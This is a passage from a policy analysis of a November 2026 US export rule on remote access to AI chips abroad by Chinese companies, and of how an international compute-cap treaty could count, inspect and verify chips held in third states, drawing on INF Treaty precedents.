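Neither reading adds up what one customer rents at several independent sites. The rule combines data centres only if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explains as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, with each site below the threshold.

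| Unlinked sites with 757 H100s each for restricted companies | Total H100e | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,056 | INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia |
| 50 | 37,850 | Tencent's contract in Japan |
| 1,321 | 1,000,000 | All the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The last row is unrealistic because it would require finding more than a thousand willing operators. A large company with good intermediaries could plausibly find fifty.

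An older provision, Section 744.23, makes even this harder than the table suggests. Since 2023 it has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this covers a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and the provision has no 12-million threshold. A site with 757 H100s for one Chinese tenant would therefore need at least as many for other customers to avoid this requirement. Three unrelated Chinese tenants with 250 each could apparently still fill a small site, because none would use more than half.

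The tenant also can't easily combine the sites for a single training run. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing to let distant data centres work together. But long connections add delay, and an operator that installed such equipment would have created linked data centres. A tenant could instead connect the sites with its own software over ordinary lines, exchange data less often and accept a slower run. The sites might then count as linked without any of the operators knowing.

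Inference doesn't have this problem, since each site can answer its own users' requests. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs much more effectively than it restricts the total compute Chinese companies can use. A treaty that capped each state's total compute would require adding up a customer's rentals everywhere.

### When the tenants change

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive but have several two years later. If the new customers take the data centre past the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence under the rule, even if that owner or operator had no part in importing the chips.

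BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", a term in US export law for a handover within a foreign country. Suppose a Japanese film studio stops renting 1,000 H100s in Osaka and a Chinese laboratory rents them the next day. The chips haven't moved and the operator still owns them, but BIS counts this as a transfer. Suppliers who sell chips without a licence must warn the buyer that such a change would require a licence.

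This provision keeps the limit in force for the life of the chips. Without it, the limit would apply only on the day of delivery, and an operator could buy chips for a respectable first customer and replace that customer a month later. It is also the provision that depends most on operators reporting themselves, because a supplier has no particular reason to check a data centre between delivery and the next order.

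### The customer's customers

For new shipments, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and must be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before it ships.

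This presumption is probably the most useful idea in the rule. A reseller with a vague customer list used to be convenient for everyone, but now it can stop the data centre from getting its next delivery. But the company that has to ask about customers also wants to make a sale, so it will be tempted to accept a vague answer.

The ownership questions also cover more companies than the definition of a restricted company does. A Singaporean start-up with its own headquarters and a 30% Chinese shareholder is not obviously restricted, but it would show up in the checks. BIS wanted to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rule. Holland & Knight read the note on checks as extending "ultimate parent" from ownership to control, which leaves operators to judge how much Chinese influence is too much.

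BIS's introduction to the rule also extends it to customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. Suppose a French laboratory rents 1,000 H100s in Sweden and runs a model there for a Chinese carmaker. Under a literal reading of the rule, the supplier of the Swedish data centre would need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also interprets the rule as covering models supplied to Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed companies to offer access to finished models. If BIS enforces the new wording strictly, this hardware rule will restrict a large trade in AI services.

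### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that served Chinese customers on a large scale before the rule appeared need a licence to keep serving them, and must obtain it within 90 days after the rule takes effect, by 17 February 2027. BIS must issue the licence by then, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how fast the agency works.

The provision is loosely drafted. It applies to a "significant" volume of compute without defining the word, although A&O Shearman (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026) considers it reasonable to expect the 12-million threshold to apply here too. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The stated consequence of going without one is to "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but much less so for one whose building is full and whose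 chips will last for years.

A grace period is reasonable for people with contracts and loans, but it could also give a laboratory that expected to lose its access in February enough time to finish a large training run and take the weights home. A treaty could let existing customers keep their access for a transitional period but forbid them to start large new runs.

### Five countries and the American exemption

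The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS regards the risk of diversion there as unacceptable. A Malaysian operator whose only customer is a local hospital now needs a licence for even one advanced chip. When reviewing applications, BIS considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A host government can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting a licence by helping the US police data centres.

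Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from these country licences, provided their suppliers file the monthly reports. This exemption appears large because American companies run some of the biggest sites in the region, including the cluster Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor.

But the exemption removes only the country licence requirement. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres run by American companies. Oracle can bring as many chips into Johor as it likes, but would need a licence for those shipments if it planned to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The drafters relaxed the limits on where chips may go for buyers they could supervise, but kept the limits on who may use them. New START similarly allowed bombers to visit foreign airfields while still counting them towards their owner's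 total.

Like the Diffusion Rule, the exemption treats companies unequally. An American company can build a data center in Johor if it files monthly reports, while a Malaysian company building there has to wait for the US government's permission.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The threshold and the 90-day deadline do not apply to computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Online shops and social media companies depend on these systems. The system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

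BIS reasons that ranking videos doesn't threaten national security the way advanced models do. That is fair for the software alone. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary.

The exemption depends on how the hardware is used, but that use can change within hours. A company with 20,000 H100e in Johor for ranking videos could perform 10²⁴ operations of training in about 35 hours at 40% utilisation. It could do this over a weekend and return the chips to ranking videos on Monday. This would break the rule, but it would not appear in the exporter's report.

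The definition may also become harder to apply as companies combine the two kinds of system. A company whose shopping app ranks products with one model and writes the descriptions with another would have to run the models on separate hardware to keep the first exempt. An agreement that exempted some uses of chips would need either a way to see how the chips were being used or a cap on the hardware allowed for each exempt use.

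### Doubts about legal authority

US export law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out remote access to a chip doesn't seem to be any of these, and BIS used to agree. WilmerHale quotes its earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS had held this position for nearly twenty years.

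The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can regulate remote access by explicitly giving it that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsored a Senate version, but the Senate has not passed it. If the bill has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

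BIS had argued for the bill but now says it can act without it. An operator that challenged the rule in court would presumably ask why BIS wanted a power it says it already had.

The doubts are greatest about the parts of the rule that apply when nothing is shipped, namely the change of tenants that counts as a transfer and the 90-day licence for services that already existed. The licence for new chips going to a data centre with large Chinese tenants is less doubtful, because it resembles the controls BIS has long used to block exports for particular uses. If a court struck out only the weaker parts, the rule would still control the supply of new chips, but not the million or so H100e that Chinese companies already rent.

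BIS's reading of the older section 744.23 is also disputed. BIS states in the introduction to the new rule that the section "has never been limited" to sales in which the Chinese company receives the chips. Under this reading, a data centre built mainly for one Chinese tenant may have needed a licence since 2023. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

BIS's claims about past deployments will surprise many operators. BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions that stood in the way of renting compute to China, as National Law Review recalls, and operators could also point to its older advice on cloud services. Morrison Foerster calls the claims "significant but contestable". The operators seem to have the stronger argument, at least on fairness, because a company can hardly comply with an interpretation that the agency has not yet announced. The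 threat may still be useful to BIS, since an operator that fears a penalty for past deployments has a strong reason to cooperate now.

The rule's origin is also unusual. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale take the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS will still decide the licence applications, and a case-by-case standard gives it wide discretion to be generous or strict.

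### The case for controlling the cloud

The press release justifies the rule as treating rentals consistently with sales. The argument is logical, but it assumes that the ban on sales is itself consistent, and by November 2026 the ban had become less consistent. A 15 January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed licences for sales of certain chips to China, subject to conditions. Two conditions were that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half of those to American customers, and that the buyer screen remote users.

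Renting chips may remain slightly easier than buying them. A&O Shearman reports a presumption of denial for sales of the more powerful chips to companies from China, whereas applications under section 744.24 get case-by-case review.

A stronger argument from supporters is the amount of compute at stake, which ChinaTalk puts at about a third of what China can use for its most advanced training. Few other measures could remove as much capacity so quickly. Smuggled chips are hard to find and Chinese factories are beyond American control, whereas rented chips are in known buildings whose operators want more American hardware.

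The rule should also reduce the influence that Chinese companies have gained over their hosts. An operator that depends on one tenant will usually take that tenant's side, and each long-term contract made a later restriction more expensive for the host.

### The case against

Opponents reply that the United States has given up leverage, because a threat to cut off Chinese laboratories loses its value once carried out. This objection would be stronger against an outright ban. Because BIS can grant licences, it can still offer access in exchange for something else, though Chinese companies will now be more reluctant to rely on that access.

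Retaliation is a more immediate risk. Nobody can predict how much harm to itself China would accept to restrict rare earth exports again, but its 2025 restrictions are recent enough that American officials must have considered them.

The United States may also learn less about Chinese AI if laboratories move from foreign data centres, where they leave records with the operator, to chips in China. This loss is probably modest if Tan is right that Chinese companies preferred foreign sites because American intelligence agencies have less power there. The customer checks and licence applications should provide some new information, at least about companies that follow the rules.

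Another objection is that the rule pushes Chinese laboratories towards domestic chips. This objection is weak while those chips are scarce, but it becomes more serious over several years. A Chinese laboratory that cannot rent Nvidia chips has to adapt its software to domestic ones, which gives their manufacturers a dependable customer. Nvidia could also lose orders from every operator that bought chips for Chinese tenants.

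The early reactions fit both sides' expectations. The warnings of delays at Tencent and Moonshot suggest that the restriction does harm, but they don't show how long the harm will last, and the argument about Chinese chips depends on that.

### Reach into other states' territory

A Japanese company that operates a data center in Osaka and has a Chinese customer may not be breaking any Japanese law, but it now needs the US government's permission to expand. The United States claims jurisdiction based on the origin of the chips, and that jurisdiction continues through every later sale. If a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own server, the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply when the seller knows of a prohibited use.

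The United States has also warned host governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the rule lists possible consequences: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a worse status in the export control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. A government could thus lose access to chips, or face tariffs on unrelated goods, for failing to enforce a restriction it never agreed to.

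Malaysia had begun to adjust the week before the rule appeared, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a register would help enforce any location limit, and Malaysia would own the information. It might have introduced one anyway for the sake of its electricity grid, but the timing suggests that it wanted to look cooperative.

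This kind of pressure can get quick results from a small state that needs American chips, but it also gives that state a reason to look for another supplier.

### What a treaty could borrow

Several parts of the rule would work in an agreement between countries with little change. It measures access to chips, whether a company buys or rents them. It looks through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent, counts linked buildings as one, and continues to apply after delivery. The rule also presumes that a data centre that won't identify its customers is hiding something, so investigators don't have to prove it.

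The treaty would have to count compute by customer rather than by data centre. Under the American rule, each supplier asks about one data centre and its links, and nobody is responsible for adding up a customer's rentals around the world. A treaty body that received reports from every operator could add them up and count the total against the customer's home state. The treaty would also need fixed numbers where BIS has discretion. Case-by-case review can work when one government decides, but in a treaty it would give somebody a veto over everyone else's data centres.

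The rule's power does not carry over to a treaty, because it comes from demand for US chips. An operator in Johor obeys because it wants next year's Nvidia chips and can't get anything as good elsewhere. The operator of a data centre filled entirely with Chinese-designed chips from Chinese factories would have much less to fear from BIS. If such chips become competitive and plentiful, the rule will restrain fewer and fewer sites even if nobody repeals it. A treaty could cover all advanced chips whatever their origin, but the host states would have to agree to it, since no supplier could be counted on to punish those that refused.

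An agreement with China based on this rule would need to bind the United States as well. Section 744.24 applies only to foreign data centres, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. American authorities can watch that gap themselves when the rule is only an American export control. In an agreement with China, the same wording would let the United States rent out its computing power, about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, to anyone, while every other host country would have to account for its tenants.

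## Checking hardware that stands in another state

If an American company owns 50,000 H100e in Malaysia, the US government can order the company to unlock the building, hand over its records and answer an inspector's questions. But only the Malaysian government can issue the inspector's visa, clear the aircraft to land and allow foreign officials to work in the country, and it has no duty to do so if it hasn't joined the agreement.

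A host state may also be willing to admit inspectors but unable to give them access. Malaysia, for example, might be a party to the agreement, while the chips are on a foreign base or in a data embassy that Malaysian officials may not enter. An agreement therefore needs separate commitments from the state responsible for the chips and the state that controls access to the site.

### Soviet inspectors at American bases

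The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve this problem for the INF Treaty of 1987. All 429 deployed American missiles covered by the treaty stood in four allied countries, and a fifth, the Netherlands, had an operating base but no missiles. Without those countries' consent, Soviet inspectors could have visited factories and depots in the United States but none of the operating bases.

According to Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Soviet Union had 133 sites with missiles, launchers or support structures, seven of them in allied countries. The United States had 33, with 12 in allied countries. (Richter's text gives an American total of 34, but the breakdown adds up to 33.)

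| Host state | Whose missiles | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | American | 6 |
| Belgium | American | 2 |
| Britain | American | 2 |
| Italy | American | 1 |
| Netherlands | American | 1 |
| East Germany | Soviet | 6 |
| Czechoslovakia | Soviet | 1 |

The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) defined a "basing country" as any third country where a party's missiles, launchers or support structures had stood at any time after 1 November 1987. That date was five weeks before the signing, so neither side could avoid inspections in a host state by quickly moving its missiles out. Missiles in transit did not make a country a basing country. Article XI gave each party the right to inspect sites in the other's territory and in the basing countries.

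Two states cannot create a right to inspect sites in a third, so each superpower had to get its own allies to agree. In the inspection protocol, as reproduced by FAS, each side noted the other's assurance that its host countries had consented. The United States obtained this consent in writing three days after signing the treaty, in the *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1987), which also included West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain.

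The five hosts promised to help with inspections and took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its sites in the host countries. If Belgium had turned inspectors away, Moscow would have complained to Washington. In return, the United States could not accept changes to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts without their consent.

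The hosts made the slow decisions before any inspection began. Each had 15 days to object to a name on the Soviet list of inspectors, and could do so only because of a criminal offence or an earlier expulsion. It had to provide visas valid for at least two years within 25 days of receiving the list. Each host also named an airport where inspectors would arrive. The hosts could examine the inspectors' equipment, choose their route and nominate officials to escort them.

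### Notice times

The treaty and the agreement with the hosts set a deadline for almost every step of a short-notice inspection:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors announce that they are coming | At least 16 hours before they land |
| Host approves the flight plan | Within 90 minutes of hearing about it |
| Inspectors name the site | 4 to 24 hours after they land |
| Site stops moving missiles out | Within 1 hour of the naming |
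| Inspectors reach the site | Within 9 hours of the naming |

A host could therefore know for 20 hours or more that inspectors were coming without knowing which site they would visit. The site had at most nine hours' warning, and no missile could leave it after the first hour.

These times would work reasonably well for counting chips, because nobody can remove 20,000 of them from a data centre in an hour without leaving obvious traces. But an operator can stop a banned training run in seconds and spend the rest of the nine hours deleting the logs, so the same times would work badly for finding out what the chips were doing.

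The treaty also limited each side to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five. No more than half could take place in any one host state, which protected West Germany, where half of the American sites in Europe were located. The limit was worthwhile because inspections placed a considerable burden on the hosts, which, Richter reports, had to set up new units in their armed forces and ministries and keep staff available around the clock.

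Inspectors could make short-notice visits only to sites that the two parties had declared, and the host countries' consent did not cover missiles they owned themselves. West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria got rid of their own missiles between 1991 and 2002 without any inspection under the treaty. A chip agreement closely modelled on the treaty would admit inspectors to an American company's data centre in Johor but not to a Malaysian company's building next door.

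The list of states involved also changed when the Soviet Union broke up. Six of its successors had sites open to inspection, and the United States had to arrange new entry airports and communication links with several of them. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, chose not to take part in inspections. An agreement on chips should say that a host's consent also binds any state that later takes over the territory.

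### What host states would have to promise

For chips, the INF model would require each party to get the host state's written consent to inspections wherever the party's companies own or operate a large cluster. No more chips could go there until the host consented. If it refused, the company would have to build somewhere else.

The INF Treaty had only seven host states, each an ally of the superpower whose sites it hosted, whereas Richardson and colleagues found data centre projects in 123 countries. Negotiating a separate agreement for each pair of countries would take years. A standard text that any host could sign, even without joining the main agreement, would be much quicker. It should cover visas, flights, and the inspectors' immunity and equipment, because a host could use any of these to delay an inspection.

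Inspecting bases and other protected premises requires a second consent, from the state that controls the site. The INF Treaty shows that armed forces can accept inspections even at nuclear bases. To help protect secrets, the treaty let inspectors look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold a missile, a missile stage, a launcher or its support equipment, and their escorts took any photographs.

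On a base with AI chips, a size rule would still give inspectors a reason to open almost every room, because a single GB300 rack exceeds the MIRI draft's threshold and fits in a large cupboard. Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres on military sites. This seems right, since a government has legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out of the rest of a base, and outsiders cannot tell those reasons from an excuse. Scher and colleagues mention that it might be preferable under some agreements to treat AI data centres as military facilities because they could be so dangerous. But a state could guard a civilian data centre heavily without putting it on a military base.

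Checking is hardest when the host country has not joined the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a party with a facility in a non-party's territory to take all necessary measures to get inspectors in. If it fails, it must show that it tried. A party has the same duty when a site in its own territory is controlled by a non-party, such as an American base in a country that has joined an agreement without the United States. This is a sensible minimum, but a party can meet it even if no inspection happens. A chip agreement could add a consequence, such as a deadline for moving the chips to a country that admits inspectors.

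Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan as a more encouraging precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by its principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. It could also suit other hosts if they got something in exchange. Scher and colleagues' draft presumes denial for chip sales to non-parties, so an obvious incentive would be to relax that presumption for hosts that accept inspectors.

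### Inspection terms in the MIRI draft

Article V of the MIRI draft requires declared data centres to be accessible for physical inspection. It suggests, as an example, that a team should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Almost any data centre in Johor would pass this test easily, while a ship in mid-ocean or a satellite would fail. But the test covers only the journey from the airport. A data centre could be an hour's drive away in a country that takes three weeks to issue a visa, so the draft also needs deadlines for host states like those in the INF Treaty.

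Article X provides for a challenge inspection of a suspected site that nobody has declared. The host state must grant access within 24 hours of the request. During that time, others may watch the site, and officials of a party may inspect people and vehicles that leave. These checks would stop someone from driving away with chips, but the operator could send a model's weights abroad over the network in minutes. The clause should also require the site to preserve its logs and record outgoing traffic from the moment of the request.

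Several of the terms assume that the site belongs to the state where it stands:

- The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. A country with many foreign data centres could use up its quota on other states' hardware, and a later suspicion about its own would have to wait. Counting each inspection against the owner's state would avoid this.
- The inspectors need the approval of "the Party being inspected". If a Chinese company owns a suspected site in Thailand, that could mean either Thailand or China.
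- A non-party has no duty to grant access. The draft's executive council may ask it for information, and parties may gather intelligence about it. After that, the draft relies on pressure such as sanctions, with force as a last resort.

The voting rule may be a bigger obstacle than any of these, because a challenge inspection needs consensus in the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own companies' data centres or of a friendly host country. The earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website required only a majority of a 15-member council. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having the two countries run their own verification efforts and by giving inspectors continuing access to declared sites, though that access doesn't extend to undeclared ones.

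### Chips that report their own location

A chip could help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a query to a chip and gets an answer one millisecond later. The signal can have travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 kilometres. Either way, the chip isn't in China, because even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore,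 and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

But the same circle includes the data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. The check can't show which of the three countries the chip is in, and a territorial counting rule depends on the country. The strait between Singapore and Johor is about one kilometre wide at the causeway, which adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip. An ordinary network delay of a tenth of a millisecond adds ten kilometres to the estimate. Near a border, the server would have to be in or beside the data centre, and the host would have to allow it there.

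Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow answer may just mean a slow connection. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could still cheat by using another computer near the server to answer. A chip that is switched off or in a crate doesn't answer, so the agreement would have to treat a long period without answers as a reason for a visit.

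Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. The software would be optional and available first for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An optional tool helps honest operators keep track of their hardware, but smugglers won't install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it wasn't allowed to be. Neither Nvidia's software nor the bill would cover Chinese-made chips, which an agreement between states would have to include.

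Other technical checks monitor what the chips are doing. The MIRI draft lists cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matches. It also lists mechanisms built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop such mechanisms so that they could resist tampering by a capable state, and they had seen no significant progress by late 2025. Until those mechanisms are ready, they think inspectors need ongoing physical access, which again depends on the host.

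### Finding undeclared sites from outside

Inspectors can visit a hidden data centre only after someone has found it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100e. A site of that size stands out because it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery normally found on much bigger buildings. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units look like those on many other buildings, and at 100 H100e the whole installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

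Electricity use also becomes less revealing as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site that small.

Verification also depends on the host state. Satellites work without its help, but surveillance aircraft need permission to use its airspace, and inspectors who want electricity records need its power companies to cooperate. If a non-party refuses both, other states can rely only on satellites, intelligence agencies and whatever employees or suppliers are willing to disclose.

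Public information leaves large gaps. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites gives locations for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million chips to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China as a country, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That remainder is a rough and not very reassuring ceiling on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

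The 10-megawatt figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But even a large improvement would not let satellites detect sites at the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e, which is about 600 times smaller than what they reliably find. At that scale, an agreement has to depend on sales records, whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory.

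### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

Most of these checks answer only one of the questions that a counting rule might ask.

| Check | Where is the chip? | Who owns it? | Who is using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector reads serial numbers on site | Yes | Only if matched with sales records | No |
| Signal timing | Within a certain distance | No | No |
| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | No | No |
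| Sales and company records | Where the seller sent it | Usually | No |
| Monitoring of the chip's work | No | No | No, but it can reveal what the chip is doing |
| The operator's customer records | No | No | Yes, if the customer is who it claims to be |

In the Johor example, the data centre has a Singaporean owner and a Chinese tenant. Inspectors could find the building in satellite images and confirm on a visit that it holds 20,000 H100e. Sales records would identify the owner. All of this evidence could be accurate without revealing that the user is Chinese. Perfect location tracking wouldn't reveal it either, because the chips never leave Johor.

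An agreement with a user rule has to give inspectors access to contracts, payments and login records as well as to the machine hall. The US rule of November 2026 makes suppliers ask about a data centre's customer checks, but that works only while the operator wants more American chips. In a treaty, the host would have to require its operators to keep the records and let inspectors read them. Some hosts' privacy or banking laws may forbid this, and a host should have to change those laws before it signs, because inspectors can't resolve the conflict themselves.

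## Putting the clause together and testing it with numbers

An article capping each party's compute must have about nine lines to cover the cases discussed so far. Each line has a loose version and a strict one, and governments will disagree about which to choose.

### A sample article

| Line | Loose version | Strict version | Who would ask for which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic limit | Each party keeps its installed chips at or below its cap. | Each party stays at or below its cap at all times, including chips in storage. | Loose: states with large orders on the way. Strict: their rivals. |
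| 2. Counting rule | A party counts the chips in its territory. | A party counts the chips that its government and companies use. If the user's state has not joined, the owner's state counts them, and failing that the host. Idle chips count toward the owner's state. | Loose: states that rent abroad. Strict: hosts, and states that rent little. |
| 3. Transit | Chips do not count for up to 30 days per trip. | Chips travel switched off and sealed, for 14 days in total, and count toward the sender until the receiver confirms their serial numbers. | Loose: chip makers and exporters. Strict: states worried about smuggling. |
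| 4. Temporary stays | A party may keep chips abroad temporarily if it gives notice. | A party may keep up to 10,000 H100e abroad for 60 days a year. They still count, and inspectors may visit. | Loose: states whose forces operate overseas. Strict: the neighbours of likely hosts. |
| 5. Bases and protected premises | The article does not apply to bases, embassies or data embassies. | The article applies there. The state that controls the site declares the chips and admits inspectors. | Loose: states with foreign bases. Strict: states without any. |
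| 6. Hosting | A party may host foreign chips under its own laws. | A party hosts only chips that some party counts, at sites open to inspectors. | Loose: countries that earn money from data centres. Strict: states with few friendly hosts. |
| 7. Remote access | Parties encourage data centres to know their customers. | Data centres report each customer, its ultimate parent and its use to the treaty body, which adds up the customer's total. | Loose: cloud companies and their tenants' governments. Strict: the tenants' rivals. |
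| 8. Existing contracts | Contracts signed before the agreement run to their end. | Parties have 12 months to bring them under the cap, and tenants start no large training runs in that time. | Loose: tenants, operators and their banks. Strict: states with few such contracts. |
| 9. Evasion | Parties do not intentionally use third states to get round the limit. | No party does through another state or company what it may not do itself, including by selling chips and renting them back. | Loose: states with complicated company structures. Strict: almost everyone else. |

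Few governments would want the same column for every line. A state with many foreign bases and no rented chips, for example, would ask for a loose version of line 5 and a strict version of line 7.

The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a partial model for the ban on evasion. It forbids parties to rotate small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or to break up a cluster so that it no longer has to be in a declared facility. Neither rule mentions third states, so the strict version of line 9 adds them. The loose version depends on proving intent, which is hard when a transaction also has a business purpose. Even the strict version can't replace the other eight lines, because the parties would argue over what counts as evasion.

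### One state under the cap

Suppose a state has 1.8 million H100e at home, which its own companies own and use. They use another 1.0 million abroad, owning 0.2 million and renting 0.8 million. The first two figures are close to ChinaTalk's April estimate for China, while the split between owned and rented chips is illustrative. The agreement caps the state at 1.5 million.

Counted by territory, the state has 1.8 million H100e, which is 0.3 million over the cap. It can comply by moving 0.3 million to a neighbouring country and still use all 2.8 million.

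It has 2.0 million when counted by owner and must shed 0.5 million. The 0.8 million it rents don't count, so it can still use 2.3 million. If it sold the 0.5 million to a foreign company and rented them back, it would have the use of 2.8 million again. An owner rule without a strict line 9 may therefore achieve no more than a territorial rule.

If chips are counted by user, the state has 2.8 million and must cut that by 46%, to 1.5 million. It could end all its rentals, which account for 0.8 million, and then sell, scrap or rent out 0.5 million of its own chips. Switching off those 0.5 million instead would not be enough under the strict line 2, because idle chips count toward their owner's state.

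Exempting existing contracts can undo much of this. If the 0.8 million rented chips stay outside the count until their contracts expire, the state keeps 2.3 million chips, the same as under an owner rule. If the contracts expire evenly over five years, the state still has about 2.0 million after two years and reaches 1.5 million only at the end of the fifth.

The other exemptions shelter far less in this example:

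| Exemption | H100e outside the count | Can the state use them? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing contracts | 800,000 at first | Yes |
| Five foreign bases with 30 spare megawatts each | 105,000 | Yes |
| Transit for 30 days, with 500,000 H100e of new chips a year | 41,000 | No |
| Rentals at 50 unlinked sites, each just under a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP | 38,000 | Yes, mostly for inference |

Given these numbers, negotiators should work on contracts rather than spend weeks on transit, though they may be drawn to transit because arms-control treaties contain so much language for it.

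### Three more states

A cap looks different once other countries have caps too. Call the first state Tenant. Host has joined the agreement and has data centres full of foreign chips. Outsider has not joined. Landlord has joined, and its companies own many chips but rent most of them to others. Together the four have 4.0 million H100e:

| Millions of H100e | Located in | Owned by companies from | Used by companies from |
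|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| 0.1 | Host | Tenant | Tenant |
| 0.4 | Host | Landlord | Tenant |
| 0.2 | Host | Host | Host |
| 0.1 | Outsider | Tenant | Tenant |
| 0.4 | Outsider | Outsider | Tenant |
| 0.3 | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |
| 0.7 | Landlord | Landlord | Outsider |

The counting rule determines each party's total and how many chips nobody counts:

| Rule | Tenant | Host | Landlord | Counted by nobody |
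|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Owner | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| User | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Each party picks the rule that suits it | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Each party counts every chip it hosts, owns or uses | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| User first, then owner, then territory | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first three rules never count a chip twice, but each one misses some chips. A territorial rule misses any chips in Outsider, and a user rule misses the chips that Outsider's companies rent from Landlord.

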